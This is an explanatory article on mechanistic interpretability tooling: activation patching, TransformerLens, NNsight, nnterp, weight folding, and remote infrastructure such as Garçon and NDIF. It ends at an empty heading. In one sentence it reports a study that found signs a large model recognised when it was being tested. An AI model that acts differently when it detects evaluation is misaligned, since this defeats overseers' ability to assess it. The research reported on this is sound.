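# Software Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability: How They Work, Who Funds Them and Whether They Speed Up Research

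## What interpretability researchers do and what software they need

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which compares only the network's inputs and outputs. Most of the work concerns large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model holds billions of parameters (the numbers that training sets) and computes new internal values for every piece of text it processes. Nobody can follow these calculations by hand, so researchers depend on specialised software to find, copy, replace and display the internal values.

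Opinions differ on what counts as explaining a network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They describe a loop for reaching this understanding, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, test the guess, and revise the guess or the choice of parts when the test fails.

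### How a transformer makes a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words usually take one token and rarer ones take several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

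Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and only from earlier ones. It consists of several attention heads, which work side by side and each copy something different. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

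This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can work out how much any single part contributed to it, which is a major reason transformers can be analyzed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities. To write more than one token, the model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

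An activation is an intermediate vector that the model computes at one layer and token position. Companies that sell access to a model typically return its text but not its activations, so outside researchers work mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run after accepting the licence.

Researchers can read an activation or change it. The logit lens, a popular technique for reading activations, applies the final conversion step at an earlier layer to estimate roughly which token the model would predict if it stopped there. But later layers may overwrite what the lens picks up, so reading alone cannot establish that the model uses the information. To establish that, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes. They usually do both with a hook, a function attached to a named point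 in the model that can read or replace the activation there.

A neuron is a single number in an MLP's inner vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that appear to stand for one concept. They often use a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder to find features. A circuit is a set of connected model parts or features that together produce a behaviour.

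### A worked example with two names

The best-known test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports accuracy of roughly 80%, probably because it counts a success only when the correct name ranks above every other token.) Researchers keep using this artificial task because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and they can compare their results with earlier findings.

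Suppose a researcher wants to know where the model holds the information that John is the one giving. Activation patching answers this by copying an activation from one run into another. It takes a second sentence that differs in just the relevant respect. Here "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", and the right answer flips to "John". In every run the researcher records the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". With made-up values that keep the arithmetic easy:

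1. The clean run processes the original sentence and saves its activations. The difference is 3.
2. The corrupted run processes the altered sentence. The difference is −1, so the model now favours "John".
3. The patched run processes the altered sentence again, but at one place (say, the residual stream at the altered name, the third in the sentence, after a middle layer) a hook overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run. The difference is 1.

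The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5

On this scale, 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the original behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same scale. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently push against the correct name, and restoring one of them can bring the score below 0.

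Researchers subtract one logit from the other, even though the probability of "Mary" is easier to explain. One reason is that some parts of the model raise both names' logits because a name should come next, and subtraction cancels their contribution. Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

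This experiment tests whether the patched activation is enough, by itself, to restore the behaviour on this kind of sentence. The patch closed half the gap between the two sentences, but that does not mean half of the mechanism is located there. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the clean activation is necessary, and the two tests can give different results. For example, if a later part of the model needs two inputs and both are corrupted, restoring only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant even though both are needed.

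The result also depends on choices that researchers can easily make carelessly, such as how to corrupt the sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names with another common method, adding random noise to the key token, and found that the two identified different heads as important. Even when they used the logit difference as the measure, they found with each method only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the correct name to the output. To find their circuit of 26 heads, Wang and colleagues needed a more precise variant of patching, which targets single connections between parts of the model, and a good deal of manual inspection. In outline, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit failed the hardest of the completeness tests that Wang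 and colleagues ran on it.

### The same experiment, seen as engineering

None of the above is conceptually difficult. Most of the labour is in the code, and going through the experiment again shows where.

To load a model, a researcher downloads the weights and gets them running. Newer model families differ in design. Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each replace the classic attention and MLP blocks with different variants, so code that finds "the MLP output" in one family may find nothing in another. An architecture adapter maps each family's parts onto common names. Access libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight let researchers read and change activations without writing the underlying code themselves. GPT-2 small fits on a laptop. When a model is too big for the researcher's machines, a remote inference service can keep it loaded on a server and run the experiment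 there.

**Researchers have to find the right access point.** "After layer 5" is ambiguous. It could mean before or after the normalisation step, and layer 5 is the sixth layer if the code counts from zero. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 published methods and found that eight locations within a layer covered everything the methods read or wrote. A researcher can still put a hook in the wrong location without causing an error, and the experiment may then return a plausible number about a different part of the model.

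**Storing activations** is trivial for one sentence, but training a sparse autoencoder takes activations from a large body of text. So the field also has training pipelines that collect activations, learn a dictionary of features from them and save the result for others to load.

Researchers then **repeat** the patch across model components and prompts, because a single patch reveals little. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so a sweep over every layer and position of GPT-2 small takes 12 × 14 = 168 patched runs. Zhang and Nanda patched each of the 144 heads and averaged over 500 prompts, which comes to 72,000 patched runs if each prompt is counted separately, though software groups them into batches. A slow tool causes the most delay at this step, which is also where researchers have the most to gain from pipelines that record every setting and AI agents that run variations unattended.

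Researchers usually **plot** the results as a grid, with layers on one axis, positions on the other and colour showing the effect. In the two-names example, the effect should start near 1 at the altered name, then fade there in later layers as it grows at the final "to", because attention has moved the information between the two positions. A grid works for a few hundred numbers, but researchers need an interactive viewer to browse thousands of features or an attribution graph that traces which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

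**Check.** Some patches have results that researchers know in advance. Attention never uses later positions, so the nine tokens before the altered name have identical activations in both runs, and patching any of them must give 0. Patching the last layer's output at the last position must give 1. Any other result, beyond rounding error, means there is a bug. Other results are harder to interpret. The logit difference in the example rose from −1 to 1, which could mean that "Mary" gained 2 or that "John" lost 2, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause the latter. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the individual logits. When a researcher disables an important head, backup heads may compensate for as much as 70% of the lost effect, which makes the disabled head look far less important than it was. Benchmarks, which are shared tasks with agreed scoring, let researchers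 check a whole method and compare it with others.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing libraries into four groups: those that give access to a model's internals, those that learn features, those that help label features, and benchmarks. In its comparison, TransformerLens and NNsight belong only to the first group. The comparison promotes the paper's own all-in-one package, but the fragmentation it describes is real. The four groups leave out remote services and AI agents.

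### Why ordinary software does not supply this

Companies and universities already spend heavily on software for training and running these models, and interpretability researchers use it to some extent. But Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe that developers usually optimise standard machine-learning infrastructure for training a model, which is a different job from analysing a finished one. Someone training a model wants to reduce the final error and rarely needs to swap one intermediate vector for another.

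PyTorch, the framework in which programmers write most of these models, comes with hooks. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe their shortcomings in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. A standard PyTorch hook gives access only to what enters or leaves a module, the unit into which the original programmer divided the code, so researchers can't use it to read a value computed partway through a module. The hooks also slow the model down. The popular Hugging Face library can return some internals too, but only logits, attention patterns and the states between layers.

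Serving software, which runs finished models for many users at once, is a worse fit because much of its speed comes from discarding the internal values researchers want or making them hard to reach. Blum and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The server mixes tokens from different users' requests into one long block and reshuffles it at every step, so a tool has to work out which rows belong to which prompt. It also records the sequence of GPU operations once and replays it with fixed shapes and memory addresses, so an ordinary Python function cannot run in the middle. Finally, it computes attention with a method called FlashAttention, which processes the scores in small tiles and discards them, so the full table of attention scores never exists in the GPU's main memory. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in for the widely used server vLLM, built because the standard package does not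 support reading or modifying attention or activations. Large models are harder still to study because the software has to spread their weights over several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most earlier tools are limited by model size or by multi-GPU execution.

Even a well-built hook can change the computation it measures. Yu and colleagues tested capture points in a small Qwen model and found that most left the output bit-for-bit identical. Capturing attention's queries and keys at the usual 16-bit precision changed the output slightly, because the hook stopped the software from fusing two operations into one. This change is harmless for many purposes, but it is more of a problem when the finding is a small difference between logits.

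Engineers are closing some of these gaps. Blum and colleagues report that their system has up to a hundred times less overhead than existing frameworks. They ran the benchmark themselves, under the conditions of a busy production server, and someone patching GPT-2 small on a laptop would gain nothing from the reduction.

### Use, speed and understanding

Whether such tools are worth building is really three questions, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

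Adoption is whether anyone uses the tool. Downloads, citations and course materials are evidence of adoption and are easy to count, but the counts can be high because the tool came first.

A tool speeds up research if researchers finish sooner than they would have without it. A fair comparison would time the whole job, up to a result that survives the checks above, because a library that cuts a sweep from a day to a minute may only shift the delay to another step. Lincroft and colleagues saw a small example of this in a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, where one student generated more graphs than they could look at.

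A tool gives people understanding if they end up knowing something true about the model that they could not otherwise have known. By the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, they should also be able to use that knowledge to predict or control the model's behaviour. The main study in *PatchLens* shows that people can experiment more and find the work easier without a clear gain in knowledge, though its participants were learners and its test measured their general knowledge of language models. Lincroft and colleagues gave 32 non-experts their patching tool and 29 others an established interactive tutorial. In the tool group, 21 people wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 in the tutorial group, and the tool group also found the work less mentally demanding. On the knowledge test afterwards, the study could not establish that either group had learned more, or that they had learned the same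 amount.

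## Libraries that read and change a model's activations

PyTorch's hooks can already read and replace activations at the start or end of any module, so access libraries mostly offer convenience. They differ in whether they run the model's original code or a rewritten version. The first two versions of TransformerLens rebuilt every model in a common form, while NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens 3 wrap the original code. With either approach, the researcher gives up uniform names, exact agreement with the original model, or quick support for new models.

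### One intervention, written twice

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example short enough to show whole. They feed Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three neurons in one MLP to 10. The model then reverses the meaning of what it writes, for instance producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". In both versions below, `down_proj` stands for the module that takes those neurons as its input. With plain PyTorch hooks, the experiment looks like this:

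```python
def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

handle = down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
result = model(**tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
```

PyTorch calls `set_neurons` each time the module is about to run, and the function overwrites three numbers at the last position. The final line removes the hook. If a researcher forgets that line, the hook alters every later run. An experiment that touches ten places needs ten hooks, plus somewhere to store what they read.

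In NNsight, the same experiment is shorter:

```python
with model.trace(text):
    down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The code inside the block looks like ordinary Python, but in the 2024 design NNsight records it as a graph of operations instead of running it immediately. When the block ends, NNsight inserts that graph into the model's own computation and runs the two together. It then discards values from inside the block unless the researcher has called `save` on them. Because the experiment is an object separate from the model, the researcher can send it to a remote server by adding one argument.

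The graph's one firm restriction is that an edit can't feed a later activation back to an earlier point in the same run. A researcher can copy layer 3's output into layer 10 in one run, but copying layer 10's output into layer 3 takes two runs, one to save the activation and another to insert it.

Saving three lines is a minor benefit. It is more annoying that both versions use a path to `down_proj` that is specific to Llama. Llama's layers are at `model.model.layers` and GPT-2's are at `model.transformer.h`, so a script written for one fails on the other.

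### Rebuilding every model in a common form

TransformerLens solved the naming problem by replacing the model's code. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because the open-source tools he found outside frustrated him, as he recounts in the README of TransformerLens. He borrowed much of its interface from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. Versions 1 and 2 load a model in four steps:

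1. They download the weights from Hugging Face.
2. They rearrange the weights into a common layout, with a separate block of attention weights for each head.
3. They simplify the weights algebraically.
4. They run the result through TransformerLens's own transformer code, which has a named hook at each point of interest.

After that, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` means the residual stream entering layer 5, whether the weights came from GPT-2 or Llama. A researcher can repeat an analysis on another model by changing the model's name. TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, written for the older design, says that covering many subtly different models with a single implementation makes the code hard to read.

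A worse drawback was that someone had to reimplement each new architecture inside the library before anyone could study it. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2, with support for new models lagging behind the field and requests for particular models piling up.

A rebuilt model can also differ numerically from the original while still writing fluent text. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected Llama 3.1's rotary base, a constant in the formula that encodes each token's position, and added a tool for comparing logits between implementations. Version 2.9.0 made several models behave more like their Hugging Face originals, according to release notes copied in Safety's *Transformer-lens*. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* had to reset a constant in the normalisation formula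 by hand because TransformerLens overwrote the value stored with the model.

Any of these faults can occur without raising an error. The hooks work and the plot looks reasonable, but the plot describes a slightly different model from the one named in the paper.

### Folding and centring the weights

The third loading step changes the numbers on purpose. In GPT-2, a normalisation step called LayerNorm comes before each attention block and each MLP. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Then it multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Write x̂ for the vector after the subtraction and division, w and b for the learned weights and biases, and W and B for the matrix and bias of the operation that follows:

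(x̂ ⊙ w + b)W + B = x̂(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. On the right-hand side, the learned parts of the normalisation have moved into the next matrix and bias, which the library can calculate once at loading time. This step, called folding, leaves the model's output the same, apart from rounding, and gives the researcher fewer parts to think about.

Centring works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If a component adds the same amount to every entry of the residual stream, the next LayerNorm removes it. TransformerLens removes it in advance by adjusting the weights of everything that writes to the stream. It also centres the final conversion to logits, which subtracts the vocabulary-wide average from every logit. In a three-word vocabulary, logits of 5, 3 and 1 would become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities and the gaps between logits don't change, but a single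 raw logit no longer matches the original model's value.

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens did all this weight processing by default. Version 3 leaves the weights unchanged unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The migration guide describes this as the largest change in behaviour.

A small example shows how the default can alter a finding. Direct logit attribution estimates how strongly each component favours "Mary" over "John" by taking the dot product of what the component wrote to the residual stream and the Mary-minus-John direction in the final conversion matrix. Suppose the stream has only two entries, and ignore centring. Head A writes (2, 0) and head B writes (0, 1). The raw direction is (1, 1), and the final normalisation has learned weights of 0.5 and 3, so the folded direction is (0.5, 3). Head A scores higher with the raw direction, by 2 to 1, but head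 B scores higher with the folded direction, by 3 to 1.

- With raw weights, head A scores 2 and head B scores 1.
- With folded weights, head A scores 1 and head B scores 3.

The model is the same and so is its output, but the ranking of the two heads has flipped. The folded scores are the right ones, because the real model applies those learned weights before it converts the vector to logits. A script written for version 2 and moved to version 3 without the extra call would return the raw scores and no warning. (A careful researcher could keep the raw weights and multiply by 0.5 and 3 in the analysis itself, which gives the same answer as folding.)

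TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists three analyses that need the old processing to match earlier results: direct logit attribution, the logit lens, and measurements of the residual stream's size. The patching experiment with Mary and John doesn't need it, because the researcher swaps one activation for another in the same form, and the normalised effect is the same with or without it.

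Setting a head's output to zero is riskier, because two researchers could do this to the same head in the same model and get different results. The old defaults also moved a constant out of each head and into the layer's output bias, so zeroing a head removes its constant in the raw model but not in the processed one.

### Wrapping the original code

NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, so there is no second implementation that could diverge from it. It works on any PyTorch network, not just transformers. The drawback is that it inherits whatever names and conventions the original programmers chose.

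Some layers return a plain array of activations, while others return a tuple, a bundle whose first item is that array. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library switched the Llama and Qwen layers from tuples to plain arrays. Python uses the same notation, `output[0]`, for the first item of a tuple and the first row of an array, so code that had selected the activations for a whole batch of prompts could now select only those for the first prompt, without raising an error. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

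His library, nnterp, is a thin wrapper around NNsight that restores uniform names. It has a short dictionary of replacement names for each architecture, so GPT-2's `h` becomes `layers` and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`. A researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for any supported model and always get an array, because nnterp handles the tuple problem. The paper reports support for more than 50 model variants from at least 16 families.

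nnterp also runs four checks whenever someone loads a model:

- Each module's output has the expected shape. This is the kind of check that can expose a switch from tuples to arrays.
- The attention probabilities add up to 1, if the researcher has asked for access to them. If they don't, the hook is probably reading some other quantity.
- An intervention changes the model's output. A hook attached to a copy of the activation, or to something the model never uses, would fail.
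- Skipping layers preserves causality, so earlier positions still receive nothing from later ones.

Dumas reports that the checks caught the 4.54 change the day it came out. He calls them sanity checks rather than proof of correctness. That seems right, since the probabilities from the wrong layer, for example, would also add up to 1.

Access to attention probabilities is the most fragile part of nnterp. To expose them, nnterp has to turn off the faster attention methods and hook a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release that renames the variable can break the hook. Four of the 26 model classes listed in the paper did not yet support this access. Access to queries, keys and values was still on the wish list on the package page for version 1.3.0 (Dumas, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*). A researcher who wants to patch a head's queries has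 to use NNsight directly, with the model's original names.

Wrapping a model saves maintainers from rewriting it, but they still have to keep up with other people's changes to the underlying code, which now come more often. The release notes for Hugging Face's *transformers 5.0.0* announce a refactoring of the library's internals and a move from a minor release every five weeks to one every week.

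### TransformerLens 3

TransformerLens adopted the wrapping design on April 17, 2026, two months after Larson took over as primary maintainer. The new loader, TransformerBridge, reads a model's Hugging Face configuration and picks the matching architecture adapter. The adapter maps the original modules onto common components such as embedding, attention and MLP, and the bridge attaches hooks to these components under uniform names. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of writing a whole model.

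An adapter sometimes has to do more than rename things. GPT-2 calculates queries, keys and values in one multiplication, which produces a vector three times the usual length. The bridge splits this vector so that a researcher can hook the queries alone.

At launch, Larson reported support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 had started with roughly two dozen model families. Old scripts still run through a compatibility layer that translates the old hook names, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and the new `blocks.0.hook_in` return the same activation. Larson plans to remove the old loader, `HookedTransformer`, in the next major version and may also remove the translated names.

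The new loader did not let researchers split a model across several GPUs, load only the first few layers, set the context length or control whether the model moved to a device, all of which the old one allowed. Loading quantised models, which store their weights at reduced precision to save memory, still needed testing and documentation. Support for Mamba, a family of models that process text without attention, was a rough proof of concept. According to the later reference page, the new loader lets researchers split a model across GPUs, set the context length and pass in a model that they have already loaded in quantised form.

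The old library let researchers start a run partway through the model, a feature that may never come back. When patching only the last few layers, they could skip the earlier ones, which give the same result every time. In a wrapped model, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. According to TransformerLens's documentation, starting in the middle would mean either rewriting that code at runtime, which breaks easily, or skipping layers in a way that corrupts the model's state.

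The same name can also refer to different activations in different models. The old name `hook_mlp_in` gives the residual stream before normalisation in most supported models, but gives the stream after attention in OLMo 2, which places its normalisation differently. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* adds to the confusion by listing `attn.hook_out` once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of attention. The residual stream also contains everything the earlier layers wrote to it, but both have the same shape, so a shape check wouldn't reveal a mix-up. Researchers should confirm which one they have before building on it.

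### Models that load and models that someone has checked

The figure of 9,000 counts models that should load because their architecture has an adapter, though they may not all have been run. The library's support check returns "supported" and "verified" separately, and the list in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* has a column for the verification date. By early September 2026, the project claimed more than 15,000 models from over 140 architecture families on its repository page, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, and the same distinction applied.

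Verification has up to four phases. The first compares the wrapped model with the untouched Hugging Face version. The second and third test the hooks and saved activations, comparing them with the old `HookedTransformer` version where one exists. The fourth scores the text the model writes. Contributors can exempt an architecture from phases that don't suit it. Mamba models, for instance, were at first tested separately, outside the suite, but the suite now covers them.

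According to the repository's notes, contributors couldn't test the published versions of MiniMax-M2, which have more than 100 billion parameters, because their hardware was too small. They instead tested a tiny version with random weights, found exact agreement with Hugging Face, and listed the published models as unverified. This is reasonable evidence that the adapter connects the right parts, but the test can't reveal memory or precision problems that appear only in the full-size models people want to study.

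A low score can also be misleading. M2M100, a translation model, scored 38.6 out of 100 for text quality because the test didn't specify an output language, even though its output matched the original model's token for token.

Wrapping hasn't eliminated numerical mismatches either. For many architectures, the bridge does its own attention calculation so that researchers can hook the intermediate scores, and that calculation can be wrong. In one case, the bridge's code for a compressed form of attention ignored a setting for how the model encodes positions. Its results differed from the original by about 0.005 until a contributor, working with an AI assistant, corrected the code.

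Compatibility mode is a bigger worry. The suite missed two errors in it because the only tests that turned the mode on also needed the old `HookedTransformer` as a reference, and contributors had run the checks without it. The mode crashed with GLM models. With StarCoder2, it gave no sign of trouble but shifted log-probabilities by 0.032, barely above the project's tolerance of 0.03. Contributors fixed both errors. VaultGemma's adapter passed verification with raw weights, but compatibility mode moved its logits by 9.6 even with every weight-processing step turned off, compared with an average gap of 3.56 between the two names in the GPT-2 experiment. Contributors excluded the relevant phase for VaultGemma and listed the fault for later work.

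So "verified" is best read as applying to the raw model. Anyone who needs the old processing can check it by running a few prompts with compatibility mode on and off and comparing the probabilities. Folding and centring should leave these unchanged, so a difference beyond rounding error means that something has gone wrong.

### Where a library can save time

In 2024, when TransformerLens still rebuilt its models, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries: NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. In pyvene, which can run on top of NNsight, researchers describe interventions in a configuration. Baukit is a collection of utilities for tracing and editing activations on local machines. They did not time Penzai, which does similar work for models written in JAX, an alternative to PyTorch. Each of the four libraries loaded Llama-3.1-8B on a machine with four H100 GPUs and patched a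 batch of 32 prompts like the Mary-and-John one.

| Library | Loading the model | Patching one batch |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.352 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.348 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.332 s |
| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.335 s |

The paper suggests that TransformerLens loaded slowly because it converted the weights into its common format. Version 3 skips that conversion by default, so the 20.6-second load time shouldn't be assumed to apply to it without a new measurement. Patching took about the same time in every library, as it did on Gemma-7B. On GPT2-XL, a smaller model, TransformerLens took 0.205 seconds and NNsight took 0.073, a difference that the paper's summary of "comparable" performance leaves out.

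The difference of about 15 seconds in loading time adds up to about five minutes a day for someone who restarts a notebook twenty times, but it hardly matters in a large experiment. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Patching each one on 500 prompts takes about 16,000 batches, which at 0.33 seconds per batch is about an hour and a half with either library. Most of this time is presumably spent running the model, which is necessary with any library. To shorten it, a researcher needs to run fewer patches, group them better or avoid recalculating layers that haven't changed.

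Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own machines should choose a library mainly for its usability, its features and its fit with their existing work. Choosing this way probably also saves more time than choosing for speed, because researchers can otherwise spend days porting a script to another model, waiting for someone to add an architecture, or finding out why two implementations disagree. A benchmark of loading and patching times doesn't measure these delays.

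## Running experiments on models too large for one machine

However good the library, the model still has to fit in memory. The weights alone take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, which gives the following for the three sizes of Llama 3.1:

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
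| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

Activations need room on top of this, and so do gradients if the experiment uses them. A server usually holds four or eight GPUs of this kind, so the largest model needs at least two servers. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the memory but slightly changes the activations. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, estimates that models beyond about 100 billion parameters are out of reach for most academics, because of the engineering as well as the hardware. (He directs one of the services described below.)

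Researchers can study smaller models instead, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in large ones. *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of a tool for large models, cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues. They found signs that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested, but did not find this in smaller models.

### Why a notebook hook stops working

A notebook normally runs a single Python process, and a hook is a function inside that process. Hugging Face's software can spread a model's layers over several GPUs in one machine while that process still controls them, so hooks still work. When a model is spread over several machines, each one runs its own processes and holds its own part of the model, so the notebook has no module to attach the hook to.

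Large models are often split within layers as well as between them, so copying the hook to every machine isn't enough. The experiment in the previous section set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 of one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B to 10. That MLP has 14,336 neurons. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of them in order, each GPU numbers its 3,584 neurons from 0, and neuron 5490 becomes number 1906 on the second GPU. The old hook would crash because no GPU has a neuron numbered 5490. A hook that set only neuron 394 would be worse, because it would run without an error and change four neurons: 394, 3978, 7562 and 11146.

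The processes also have to stay synchronized, since each needs the others' partial results to finish a layer. If a hook stops one process, the others can be left waiting for it.

### Garçon: sending the function to the model

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal tool that solved Anthropic's problem of running experiments on models too large for one machine. A researcher starts a Garçon server by giving it a name and the location of a stored model, and the software works out how many GPUs the model needs. The researcher then connects from an ordinary notebook and works with the model remotely.

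The model has named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, where a researcher can read or replace an activation. The researcher writes a small Python function, attaches it to a probe point and requests a run. Garçon uses a tool called cloudpickle to turn the function into data, then sends it to the server. The server runs one process per GPU. One process receives the request and passes it to the others. They all carry it out in unison, and Garçon gathers the pieces of the result. Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had for running models across machines.

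Sending the function to the model also avoids moving the activations to the researcher. Suppose a researcher wants the ten pieces of text that most strongly activate each neuron. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and their 16-bit activations on a million 100-token passages would take up roughly 92 terabytes. A function on the server can keep a running top ten for each neuron and send back well under a gigabyte. Elhage and colleagues used Garçon for this kind of search and estimated that returning every activation would have made it orders of magnitude slower.

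Elhage and colleagues also kept servers running for models that people used often. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU takes a while, and a researcher who connects to a running server skips that wait. They measured the benefit as "time to first plot", a term Julia programmers use for the wait before seeing any result. People who train models rarely care about this wait, since training takes so long anyway. It matters more in interpretability, where a researcher may look at one plot, change a line and run the experiment again. The team came to use Garçon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough for a notebook.

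Anthropic published the design but not the code, which was closely tied to its own systems.

### NDIF: sending a description of the experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers outside AI companies run experiments on models too large for one machine. A team at Northeastern University builds it with a US government grant, and it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Researchers can use NNsight to write an experiment on a small local model, then send it to a large remote one through NDIF.

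Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. The experiment copies the activation at the end of "Colosseum" into the Louvre prompt after an early layer, and the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". In the 2024 design, the experiment would run on NDIF in these steps:

1. NNsight downloads a description of the model without its weights. This gives the name and shape of every part, so a laptop can prepare an experiment on a model that it could never hold.
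2. NNsight records the researcher's code as an intervention graph, saves it as text in the JSON format and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the right model, which is already loaded. A large model is divided into shards, each holding a slice of the weights, and every shard receives the whole graph.
4. The shards run the model together. When the graph needs an activation that is spread over several shards, NDIF assembles the full vector, applies the researcher's operation and divides the result up again.
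5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked with `save`.

Step 4 removes the numbering problem. Because the researcher's operation always gets the full vector, neuron 5490 is still neuron 5490.

### Getters, setters and loops

An intervention graph joins two smaller graphs. One is the model's own computation, which consists of values and the operations that turn them into other values. The other is the researcher's edit, which has the same structure. Two kinds of connection link them:

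- A **getter** takes a value from the model and passes it to an operation in the edit.
- A **setter** takes a value from the edit and passes it to an operation in the model.

In the museum example, the getter reads the layer's output for both prompts, the edit copies one vector over the other, and the setter passes the changed output to the next layer.

The combined graph must be acyclic, so following its connections forward never leads back to the starting point. A getter has the form v → a′ and a setter has the form v′ → a, where primes mark the researcher's side. For every getter and setter in an edit, no path can run from a to v or from v′ to a′. The ban on paths from a to v is the previous section's restriction that an edit can't write to a place upstream of a value it reads. Otherwise, computing the activation would require the edited value, and computing the edited value would require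 the activation.

When an experiment needs two runs for this reason, NNsight can bundle them into a session and send it as one request. The saved activation stays on the server between runs, so the researcher doesn't have to download it and upload it again. Sessions also let researchers train a small probe on a remote model, which can take thousands of runs.

### Why sharing a model is risky

A large model is too expensive to load separately for everyone who wants to patch one activation, so many NDIF users have to share a single copy. Sharing is dangerous if the server runs whatever Python code users send. A function with full access to the server's process could alter the weights for the next user, read someone else's activations, copy files or never finish.

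Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this made Garçon unsafe to share, and they say each user needed a separate copy of the model. According to the original description, however, several people could use one Garçon server, which stored their recordings separately. Both accounts make sense if the users are colleagues. Separate recordings prevent accidental mix-ups but don't protect against hostile strangers, whom a public service has to plan for.

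In NDIF's 2024 design, the server received a graph of known operations instead of a Python function. It applied the graph during one user's run without permanently changing the model. Users who asked for the weights worked with a copy. NDIF also let the companies that released the models decide who could use them. A researcher first had to download the model's description from Hugging Face, which enforces any restrictions the company has set.

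### What the speed tests measured

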